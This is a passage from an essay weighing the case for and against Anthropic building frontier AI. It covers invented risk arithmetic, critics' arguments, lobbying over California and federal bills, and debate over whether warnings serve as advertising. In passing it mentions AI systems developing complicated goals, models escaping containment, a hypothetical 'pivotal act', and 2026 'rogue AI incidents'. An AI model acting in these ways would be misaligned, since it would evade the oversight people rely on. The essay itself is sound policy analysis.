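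Carlsmith, by contrast, doesn't believe that the medical and economic benefits currently justify the existential risk of developing superintelligence, whether Anthropic or anyone else does it. He thinks even a selfish person who cares only about the near future would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research catches up. He thinks the only good justification is that somebody else may build it anyway, and he notes that people can easily abuse this argument, for instance if they just want "to be part of the action". His defence of building therefore fails if the other developers can be stopped, whereas Amodei could still defend building by pointing to the cures.

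Amodei and Zvi Mowshowitz also differ on whether safe AI is possible. Amodei believes it is, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to say this, because nothing else could justify the strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that careful operation can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers the best practice that Anthropic is racing toward "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

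Carlsmith is closer to Mowshowitz here than to his own chief executive. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knew of was either to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems hurriedly solve the problem while people struggle to check their work. He gave the technology a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

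Someone can believe AI is very dangerous and still have reason to work at Anthropic, because the counterfactual argument only requires a careful developer to make AI less dangerous than it would otherwise be. Cutting a 60% risk to 50% would count. Amodei makes the stronger claim that the risk can become very small. He needs this claim to tell the public that the result will be acceptable, and to oppose stopping even if everyone could agree to stop.

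### The arithmetic

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose that if the company abstains, there is a 90% chance that somebody builds very advanced AI, and a 25% risk of catastrophe if they do. The total risk is 90% × 25%, or 22.5%. If the company takes part, the extra competitor raises the chance that somebody builds it to 95%, but the risk of catastrophe if they do falls to 20%. The total risk is then 95% × 20%, or 19%, so on these numbers the company should take part.

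The company's participation makes AI more likely, which adds 1.25 percentage points of risk, but it also makes AI safer, which removes 4.75 points, so total risk falls by 3.5 points. The result changes if abstaining has a larger effect on other developers.

| Invented case | Chance that somebody builds it | Risk if somebody does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes part | 0.95 | 20% | 19% |
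| It abstains and rivals carry on | 0.90 | 25% | 22.5% |
| It abstains and many rivals or governments stop too | 0.76 | 25% | 19% |
| It abstains and the slower race leaves more time for safety work | 0.90 | 21% | 18.9% |

At 0.76 the two choices tie, and below that abstaining is better. Karnofsky, who expects only a slight slowdown even if all the worried people leave, would say that one company's exit could not lower the figure nearly that far. Someone else might say it could, because governments would be shocked into acting if a leading company shut itself down out of fear of its own product. The last row shows that abstaining may be the better choice even if it only delays AI until people know more about making it safe.

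These figures count only catastrophes. At the tie, taking part gives a 76% chance of advanced AI without a catastrophe, while abstaining gives a 57% chance of that and a 24% chance that nobody builds it. A person who cares about Amodei's cures would therefore take part at the tie, unless they were content to wait, and would abstain only if the chance of someone else building it were well below 0.76.

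Being more alarmed about AI doesn't by itself favour abstaining. If the risks double, to 50% if the company abstains and 40% if it takes part, the totals are 45% and 38%, and the advantage of taking part doubles too. Someone can therefore be very frightened of AI and still consistently choose to build it. Abstaining looks better to a pessimist who doubts that care helps much. With risks of 95% and 94%, the total is 85.5% for abstaining and 89.3% for taking part. In general, taking part lowers the total only if it cuts the danger by a larger factor than it raises the chance that somebody builds AI.

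This test is easy to pass for anyone who already thinks AI is coming regardless. With chances of 0.90 and 0.95, the company only has to bring the danger down from 25% to just under 23.7%. Most people who run an AI company probably believe they are at least that much more careful than their competitors. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, but at most one can be right. Carlsmith lists this belief among the things that keep a race going.

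The argument therefore depends on four numbers that the company estimates itself. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and Amodei did not quantify the company's effect when he set out the argument. He wrote that Anthropic's record validates the strategy and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence that its leaders are sincere, but they are much weaker evidence about the size of the four numbers, since sincere people can misjudge how much good they are doing.

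Even friends of the company have noticed how well the argument suits it. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026), a computer scientist who has long believed in Anthropic's approach, praised the company for holding back a powerful model that April. But he admitted that its reason for building AI had always sounded a little odd to him, "Convenient, even." Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people should not simply trust him, given how much Anthropic equity his family holds, and should check whether his arguments make sense. Outsiders can check his logic, but his numbers are harder to check because outsiders know less than he does about what rival companies would do.

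### Taking part and taking the lead

The company also has to decide how hard to compete, which Amodei called "a real tension". He said the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still run a race to the top, but less powerfully. He said Anthropic had tried to manage this tension for six years and had made many mistakes.

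Mowshowitz used this point to argue that a company that can raise the industry's standards from second place has little reason to accept the extra speed that comes with being first. In his view, Anthropic is racing toward both better safety practices and superintelligence, and it draws its rivals into both races.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a company in a close second place does a little less for safety, so that the risk if advanced AI is built is 20.5% instead of 20%. But it also provokes less competition, so that the chance of anyone building advanced AI is 91% instead of 95%. The total risk is then about 18.7%, slightly better than the 19% for taking the lead. Slightly different numbers would favour leading. Anthropic therefore needs a reason for having the best model on the market that is separate from its argument for taking part. Karnofsky's reason is that the careless developers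 have to be behind. This is a decent reason for keeping ahead of them, but a poor one for trying to beat a rival that is about as careful.

### Whether anyone may impose a smaller risk

Even if all the company's estimates are right, 19% is an appalling risk to impose on people who never agreed to it. The two totals also differ morally, because other people are responsible for the whole 22.5% if the company abstains, while part of the 19% is the chance that the company's own model causes the disaster. Most people think it is wrong to do something terrible merely because somebody else would otherwise do something a little worse. Carlsmith gives this as one reason a developer might drop out, since it may decide that being the one to destroy humanity is unacceptable even if someone else is going to do it anyway.

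The defenders accept much of the objection. Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also wrote that no private company should be able to put everyone alive in this kind of danger. He thinks that in a more prudent world, nobody would let any company aiming at superintelligence go ahead with what it knows now.

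He doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down on its own in the actual world, where the public is already exposed to the risk and one company's exit would not give people the choice they were never offered. If the only options really were a 22.5% risk and a 19% risk, nearly everyone would pick 19%, so the company could say that it is doing what people would want. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the company having described the options correctly. People who believe that governments could stop all the developers would want that option included.

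A more sophisticated version of the objection asks a company to follow the policy it would want every developer to follow. If they all abstained, nobody would face the risk. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both answer that this reasoning works only among people who think alike. A developer who intends to build regardless won't stop because another company does, so the company can't assume that its own choice decides what everyone else will do. This answer is sound for developers of that kind, but it is less convincing for two companies whose leaders both say they are frightened and would prefer to go slower, because each company may be the other's reason for continuing.

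Askell and colleagues write that competition, lack of time and immature science shape Anthropic's efforts, but add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." It isn't clear how a company could take full responsibility for a catastrophe that left nobody to answer to. Carlsmith is more specific. He thinks that if a company builds superintelligence only because others would, it should be ready to support efforts to stop anyone from building it until people understand far better how to make it safe. He also thinks that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

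## The case against building: anyone who believes the warnings should stop

Nate Soares, one of Anthropic's best-known critics, makes a demand much like Carlsmith's. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that was warning about superintelligence long before Anthropic existed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted on LessWrong as So8res (2026), he asked whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, and whether earning billions of dollars from it changes the answer. He said he had no confident answer to either question, but he was confident that whoever takes on the job also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

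Soares's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't act as its leaders' stated beliefs would require, so his case doesn't rest on building being wrong. Other critics who accept the danger go further, and they often combine several complaints. One is the moral claim that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on everyone else, whatever their rivals do. Another is the factual claim that Anthropic has raised the total risk by taking part.

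If somebody finds the right numbers, the counterfactual argument can in principle settle the factual claim, but not the others. A company might lower the total risk and still break a moral rule in doing so, or do much less than its beliefs require.

### The option that the arithmetic leaves out

Defenders of building usually compare taking part with abstaining. In the invented example, taking part gave a 95% chance that somebody builds very advanced AI and a 20% risk of catastrophe if they do, for a total risk of 19%. Abstaining gave a total of 22.5%. Soares's duty adds another choice, in which the company takes part but uses its money, reputation and political access to make it less likely that anyone builds superintelligence soon. Suppose this effort lowers the chance that somebody builds from 95% to 70%, but the company loses so much ground that the risk of catastrophe if somebody does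 build rises from 20% to 23%. The total risk is then 16.1%, lower than with either of the other choices.

These numbers are made up too, but they show why saying that the world is safer with a company than without it isn't a full defence of that company. That is a low bar for people who think everyone's life is at stake. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that being the best of the alternatives can still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He likes Anthropic's unusual governance and some of the stands it has made sacrifices to take. He thinks the company looks great if the problem mainly requires competence and concern for the future, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

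Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has described one way to try to change the circumstances. He was answering Amodei, who had written in late November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing, while the US looked for ways to slow China down.

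Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. As a last resort, he would build too, for much the same reason Anthropic gives. He and Amodei disagree about how much anyone should try before building.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous CA23, infers a plan from Anthropic's behaviour. The company would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, then finish the job and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Anthropic has not published such a plan. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. If Lifland is even roughly right about the years of work required, a month would help very little, and Anthropic would have to get most of the time it needs through agreements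 with rivals.

Anthropic could reply that it has to grow before it can change anything. CA23 grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Hardly anyone meets the standard of "everything in your power" for any cause, so a fairer test is whether the company gives up something large when the danger it describes is large. By late November 2026 it had given up something by bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Soares's complaint would be much stronger against a company that had done none of this. Whether it is enough depends on how close the company thinks the danger is, and some of its staff think it is very close.

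### A resignation, and who agreed with it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he said, he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private and then choose sensible-sounding words for the press.

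Coxon also explained why people who believe the warnings keep building. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to build AI themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that a private company should not launch it from its own chat channels. Rushing to solve alignment, he wrote, "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

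In the counterfactual argument, Anthropic's defenders try to show that taking part is probably better than staying out, but Coxon wants near-certainty that no other option would be better still. He thought there were other options, and was optimistic that American companies could agree to pace themselves, because warning shots such as an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had made such agreements more viable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

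The thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two researchers still working at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, wrote that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

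In these replies, both men confirmed how dangerous the staff think AI is, but neither repeated the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger said he believed the company was "trying its best", though it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The posts are strong evidence that people inside the company really do fear AI, but much weaker evidence that a better course was available, which Coxon asserted in a few sentences and his colleagues did not address.

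Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. Fortune noted that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". When a television interviewer asked Amodei later that month whether AI could kill all humans, he said that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Soares reports that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. The thread supports Coxon, since it names both companies at the start and criticizes both.

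A second former employee has explained more fully how sincere people could talk themselves into racing. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He thinks the problem starts with his colleagues' good motives, which he doesn't doubt, because people who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals come to see keeping it ahead, and each compromise that keeps it ahead, as altruistic.

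Zarkesh describes a company that at first wasn't sure it should do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually decided it was desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Along the way, it dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

He also noticed that a large part of Anthropic's justification for racing is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The more charitably it judges its competitors, especially Sam Altman, the harder its own speed is to defend, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. The example's 25% risk if others build the technology without Anthropic is largely an estimate of how careless those others are, and the people making that estimate have a reason to want it high. Zarkesh says he did not see the extent of his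 own motivated reasoning until he had left.

Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Companies usually guard these figures because they show how fast the underlying models are improving. He calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" that could help companies agree on a pace, though he admits that OpenAI may favour a pacing rule that suits it. He worries that Anthropic will find a perfectly reasonable objection to this rule and to every other one. Still, he doesn't ask Anthropic to close, because he thinks it is in an extraordinary position to do good if it can question the beliefs that got it there.

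### Broken assurances or changed minds

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, argues more harshly that Anthropic's leaders reassured people whose support they needed and later dropped the assurances without saying so. His main example is an assurance that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing the company had committed to this. Samin says that another early investor, Nishad Singh of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, got the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to move first.

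The first two versions of Claude fit that description. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. Samin wants the company to say openly that its policy changed or explain how its releases fit the old one.

Samin also thinks that nobody can hold Anthropic's leaders to their word. He doubts that the directors chosen by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could dismiss the chief executive, and he found no sign that one of these directors, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, cares much about existential risk. He quotes a message in which Amodei admitted that the hope of future investment from Gulf states could give them "some soft power" over the company. He also accuses Anthropic of putting concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backing down only after OpenAI was criticized for doing the same.

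Some Anthropic employees answered that the company had never explicitly committed to not advancing the frontier, and that this was more like a description of its priorities at the time. A reader sympathetic to them pointed out that an "impression" is much weaker than a promise, and that people in AI safety may have heard what they wanted to hear. A misunderstanding like that is plausible for one listener but less so for three who describe much the same policy, although none of them has produced a written promise.

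The best reply to Samin came from a reader who agreed that Anthropic had done some shady things but thought Samin was trying more to lower people's trust in the company than to find out what had happened. The people who run AI companies sometimes need to change their minds, and acting differently from what they once said doesn't show whether they deceived anyone. Gwern spoke to Amodei before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a policy of waiting for others may have looked quite different by 2024.

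Samin observes that Anthropic's positions keep shifting in the same direction, toward OpenAI's. If its leaders were only learning new things, some of the changes might go the other way. But competition pushes every company in the same direction, so honest leaders under pressure would drift that way as well as dishonest ones. How openly the company announced each change is better evidence of their honesty, and its record of openness on the frontier question is poor.

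Whether a company lied about its promises or later changed its mind matters less to the counterfactual argument than it seems to. Anthropic lowers the total risk mainly through what it will do later, when models are more dangerous and restraint is harder. A company that honestly revises its promises whenever they become hard to keep won't deliver much more safety than one that never meant them.

### Whether the founders sped up the field

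Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organizer, calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists." Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several other future founders worked on those models. They then left to start a company that, in Ellen's view, promised safety but competed on capabilities. He thinks that scaling up GPT and founding Anthropic each brought advanced AI so much closer that nothing else the founders did could make up for it.

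If he is right about the size of the effect, Anthropic does more harm than good by taking part. In the invented example, its care lowers the risk if somebody builds from 25% to 20%, and taking part stops being worthwhile once that risk reaches about 23.7%. If the haste Anthropic causes adds back four points, the risk is 24% and the company has done harm overall.

Ellen doesn't estimate the effect, though. He passes over the details of Anthropic's safety research because he sees no advance big enough to justify the speed-up, and because he believes nobody can ever control such systems well enough to stay safe. Anyone who believes that will think careful development is worth almost nothing compared with extra time, and will reach Ellen's conclusion whatever the size of the speed-up. The work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't count against the decision to found Anthropic, since it was already done, but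 it is a reason to doubt the founders' judgement about what speeds up a race.

Jaan Tallinn responded to the criticism of early investors like him. He wrote that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start. He acknowledged that having safety-minded investors may have helped with early recruiting. This is a good defence of Tallinn but not of the founders, whose decision to start the company mattered more if money was easy to find.

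Another reader defended the founders much as Karnofsky defends the company, arguing that if worried people stay away, they mostly leave the field to those who worry less. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 said that Ellen's essay was one-sided and many of its claims were wrong, but that he had no time for a detailed answer. Before joining or as new issues arose, he had written down events that would make him quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition of the trust without a good replacement. Other readers asked whether the company hadn't already come close to both.

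Ellen and his critics also disagree about whether AI was ever avoidable. Some defenders of early scaling had argued that delay would be dangerous because computer chips would accumulate, making later progress more sudden. Ellen answered that this assumes the technology is coming anyway, and that societies can ban a technology, especially before anyone profits from it or depends on it. A critic replied that there was little evidence anyone could have prevented progress in AI under present economic and political conditions. Better arguments probably won't settle this factual question, because neither side can rerun the years since 2019.

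### A limit on imposing lethal risk

Someone could accept all of Anthropic's numbers and still think it must not build. Suppose that in the invented example, a quarter of the 19% total, or 4.75 percentage points, is the chance that the company's own model causes the catastrophe. Other developers then account for 14.25 points, down from 22.5. By taking part, the company has reduced the risk from other developers by 8.25 points and added 4.75 points of its own.

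With eight billion people alive, the net saving of 3.5 points equals 280 million lives saved on average, and the company's own 4.75 points equal 380 million deaths. Under the counterfactual argument, only the net saving matters. On the moral-limit view, the company is responsible first for the deaths it may cause itself, and it can't cancel them by pointing to worse things that others would have done. Most people already think this way in other cases, such as when they hold that a doctor may not kill one patient and use the organs to save two others.

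If the numbers are right, a company that withdraws on principle leaves everyone more likely to die, including the people it refused to endanger. In the organ case the victim gains nothing, whereas here each person's chance of dying falls from 22.5% to 19% if the company builds. Anthropic's position is therefore closer to that of a surgeon treating an unconscious accident victim. The operation may kill the patient, but the surgeon should still operate because doing nothing is more likely to.

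This reply greatly weakens the case for an absolute limit. But the surgeon may operate without permission only because the patient can't give it, whereas most people could accept or refuse the risk from AI through their governments, however clumsily. The surgeon also isn't competing with other surgeons to operate first. So the comparison supports a company that builds AI only while there is nobody to ask and no time to ask them. Soares, Coxon and Lifland all think somebody could still change those conditions.

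A workable moral limit also needs a threshold. Drivers and airlines impose tiny risks of death on strangers, and a rule against all such risks would forbid ordinary life. If a company could reduce the chance of its own model causing extinction to one in a billion, or about eight expected deaths, few people would object on these grounds. Amodei's claim that good choices can make the risk "very small" would answer the objection if it were true and he said how small. A company does not answer the objection by showing that a rival's model would be worse.

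The staff's own estimates are currently far above any such threshold. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers AI from every developer, but if Anthropic accounted for only a twentieth of a 10% risk, its share would still be 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths.

Some people refuse to take part even though they don't expect their refusal to change the outcome. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or acquire a stake that would bias his thinking. He doubts that one person's refusal has much effect on what others choose. Jaan Tallinn invested, reasoning that AI would arrive regardless and that he could spend the proceeds on making it safer. He has said it isn't obvious that the world would be better if he had declined.

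## The case that the warnings serve the business

Other critics distrust the warnings. Some doubt that AI is especially dangerous, while others think the companies talk up a real danger because it helps their business. Frightened lawmakers might write rules that keep competitors out, or customers might conclude that a dangerous product must be powerful. People who worry about extinction may also overlook the harm that chatbots do now.

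### Fear as a route to regulation

In October 2025 Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but he said people who look closely at modern AI find "true creatures". Clark was optimistic that AI would advance quickly and that people could learn to align it. He was also "deeply afraid", because AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter and have started to help build their successors. He urged the public to make demands of companies like his, including for information about misaligned systems: "Force us to publish details on this." He also questioned other people's motives, saying that some were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that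 AI is only a tool.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Regulatory capture means a company shaping rules so that they protect it from competition. It often works through fixed costs. If a law costs every developer $10 million a year in testing and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 million spends 20%. The large company can welcome the law, and may gain from it if the small one gives up.

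Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a similar accusation that June. Reporters in Paris asked him about Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang answered that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", and so expensive that nobody else should (Fortune, 2025). He wanted companies to develop AI in the open. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe", he said (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO slams Anthropic's chief over his claims*).

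TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* reports Anthropic's reply that Huang was attributing claims to Amodei that Amodei hadn't made. The company has a point, since its counterfactual argument assumes that others will build AI whatever Anthropic does. But Huang's caricature has some basis, because Karnofsky's defence of the company requires careless AI developers to remain behind their competitors, and Anthropic has a large say in who counts as careless.

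Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman had said his firm invested in it.

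Almost everyone in this exchange had a stake in the outcome. Huang's company sells chips to AI developers, and Anthropic has lobbied for tighter limits on selling those chips to China. Sacks made his career in venture capital. If a financial interest discredits warnings about AI, it also discredits reassurances, so it is more useful to look at which laws Anthropic asked for.

### Who would have paid for California's rules

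In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't comply. That July, Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing particular precautions before any harm occurred, and it opposed a new agency to oversee the models.

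Legislators made many of these changes in August. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

This doesn't look much like an attempt to hold back start-ups, which rarely spend $100 million on training a model. Most of the direct cost would have fallen on Anthropic and a few rivals of similar size, though some founders feared that start-ups would suffer indirectly because large developers would stop giving away models for others to build on.

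Anthropic's amendments are harder to reconcile with its warnings. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions were best and that liability would give companies a reason to find out. That argument is sensible for a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars but poor for human extinction, because a penalty after the event deters a company only if a court still exists to impose it.

Wiener tried again the next year with SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Wiener, 2025) describes a "trust, but verify" approach that places public disclosure duties on the largest AI companies. The final law reserves its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill and that legislators gave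 up safety and liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

SB 53 required little new of Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and test results for its models. This suggests a better version of the capture charge than Sacks's. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei consistently favours regulation, "but only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage". On this account, such regulation would hurt big competitors, who would have to pay for practices that Anthropic has already adopted.

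We can't learn much about Anthropic's motives from its support for SB 53. That support could be in bad faith, but a company that sincerely thinks its safety practices reduce the risk of catastrophe should also want the law to impose them on everyone. We learn more from a bill on which Anthropic's interests conflict with its stated fears.

### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Both bills would make AI companies submit to outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for the evaluators and let them certify themselves, so a developer could choose the least demanding one.

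To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of allowing the model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, and would give the department no power to set stricter standards later. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

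Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out some of what Anthropic would eventually want. He said its thresholds for serious risk came from California law. He wanted courts to be able to act fast in an emergency, as they can with workplace or chemical dangers, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse. He also said some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states free to regulate. He conceded that parts of the draft needed work. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised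 changes.

Mowshowitz replied that workplaces and chemicals pose "ordinary amounts of danger", which a court can weigh against the benefits. A mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so he wants the government to be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards.

The draft is bad evidence for Sacks's theory. A company trying to scare legislators into strict rules would hardly write a weaker bill than the one already in front of them, or offer to abolish the state laws Sacks was complaining about. But the draft is fairly good evidence for the broader suspicion that Anthropic lobbies to protect itself. The company may have had an honest reason to fear official abuse, since Hashim describes it as the target of "a capricious executive branch". Even so, when it had to weigh that danger against the one it says everybody faces, it drafted much more carefully against the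 danger to itself.

### Danger as advertising

In his speech, Clark said that Anthropic's new model, Sonnet 4.5, was "excellent at coding". A few lines later he said that the model sometimes seemed aware of being a tool, and that "the pile of clothes on the chair is beginning to move". A sceptic could read both remarks as praise for the product. Nobody needs to warn about a weak product, so customers can infer from a warning that the model can do a great deal, and investors can infer that the market is enormous. A warning is also more believable than an ordinary boast because it sounds reluctant. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts and turns them into fears.

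People who make this argument often start with GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 and warned that people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam or abuse. It released a research paper and a small version of the model but held back the full version, the training data and the training code. Headlines said the model was too dangerous to release, but OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

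OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was probably sincere but premature, though the cynical reading has some support. The warning brought GPT-2 far more attention than a research model would normally get. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and it gave the model away once the feared harm failed to appear, which would be odd if withholding the model was meant to make it appealing. Clark, who worked at OpenAI with Amodei in those years, recalls that they "were a little frightened" by what they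 saw ahead. He is hardly a neutral witness, but his account fits what OpenAI did.

GPT-3 is stronger evidence for the cynics. In 2020 OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and sold access to it, partly, it said, to prevent misuse. By then, withholding the model for safety was also how OpenAI planned to make money.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 resembles both episodes. The company warned that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that attackers with such a tool could do serious damage. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to roughly fifty organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

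This time outsiders could check the warning, and they confirmed much of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that month. It became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small company network, although the network was weakly defended. In one release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws it had found with the model. Some of Anthropic's other claims looked less impressive after a test by AISLE, a security company that sells its own AI tools. AISLE showed the faulty code to small, cheap models, and many of them spotted flaws that Anthropic had presented as hard to find. But AISLE had told those models where to look, and finding the few relevant lines among millions is a large part of the job.

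Anthropic's motive is harder to judge than the truth of its warning. The company gave up the revenue from a general release, at least for a while. But it also put its best model in front of some of the world's richest potential customers, with the first uses free. It may not have had enough computing power to serve everybody anyway. A company that cared only about money might have done much the same, though it would have had less reason to let a government body test its claims.

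Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, put the sceptics' complaint into a 2026 parable about a wizard whose warnings do not come true. Listeners should trust the wizard less after each false alarm. The parable fits GPT-2 quite well but fits Mythos Preview badly, because that model could do what the company was worried about.

Warnings are also hard to score by whether disaster follows. If Mozilla fixes 271 flaws because of a warning, attackers can't use them, and the warning looks false because it worked. But a company could use that excuse for every failed prediction, so it's better to score the part of a warning that prevention doesn't affect. For example, we can test whether a model can break into a test network, rather than guess whether attackers would have caused a catastrophe with it. Recent events also fit the parable less well. Hashim writes of a summer of "rogue AI incidents" in 2026,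 which people noticed without anyone first having to predict extinction.

### The harms that are already here

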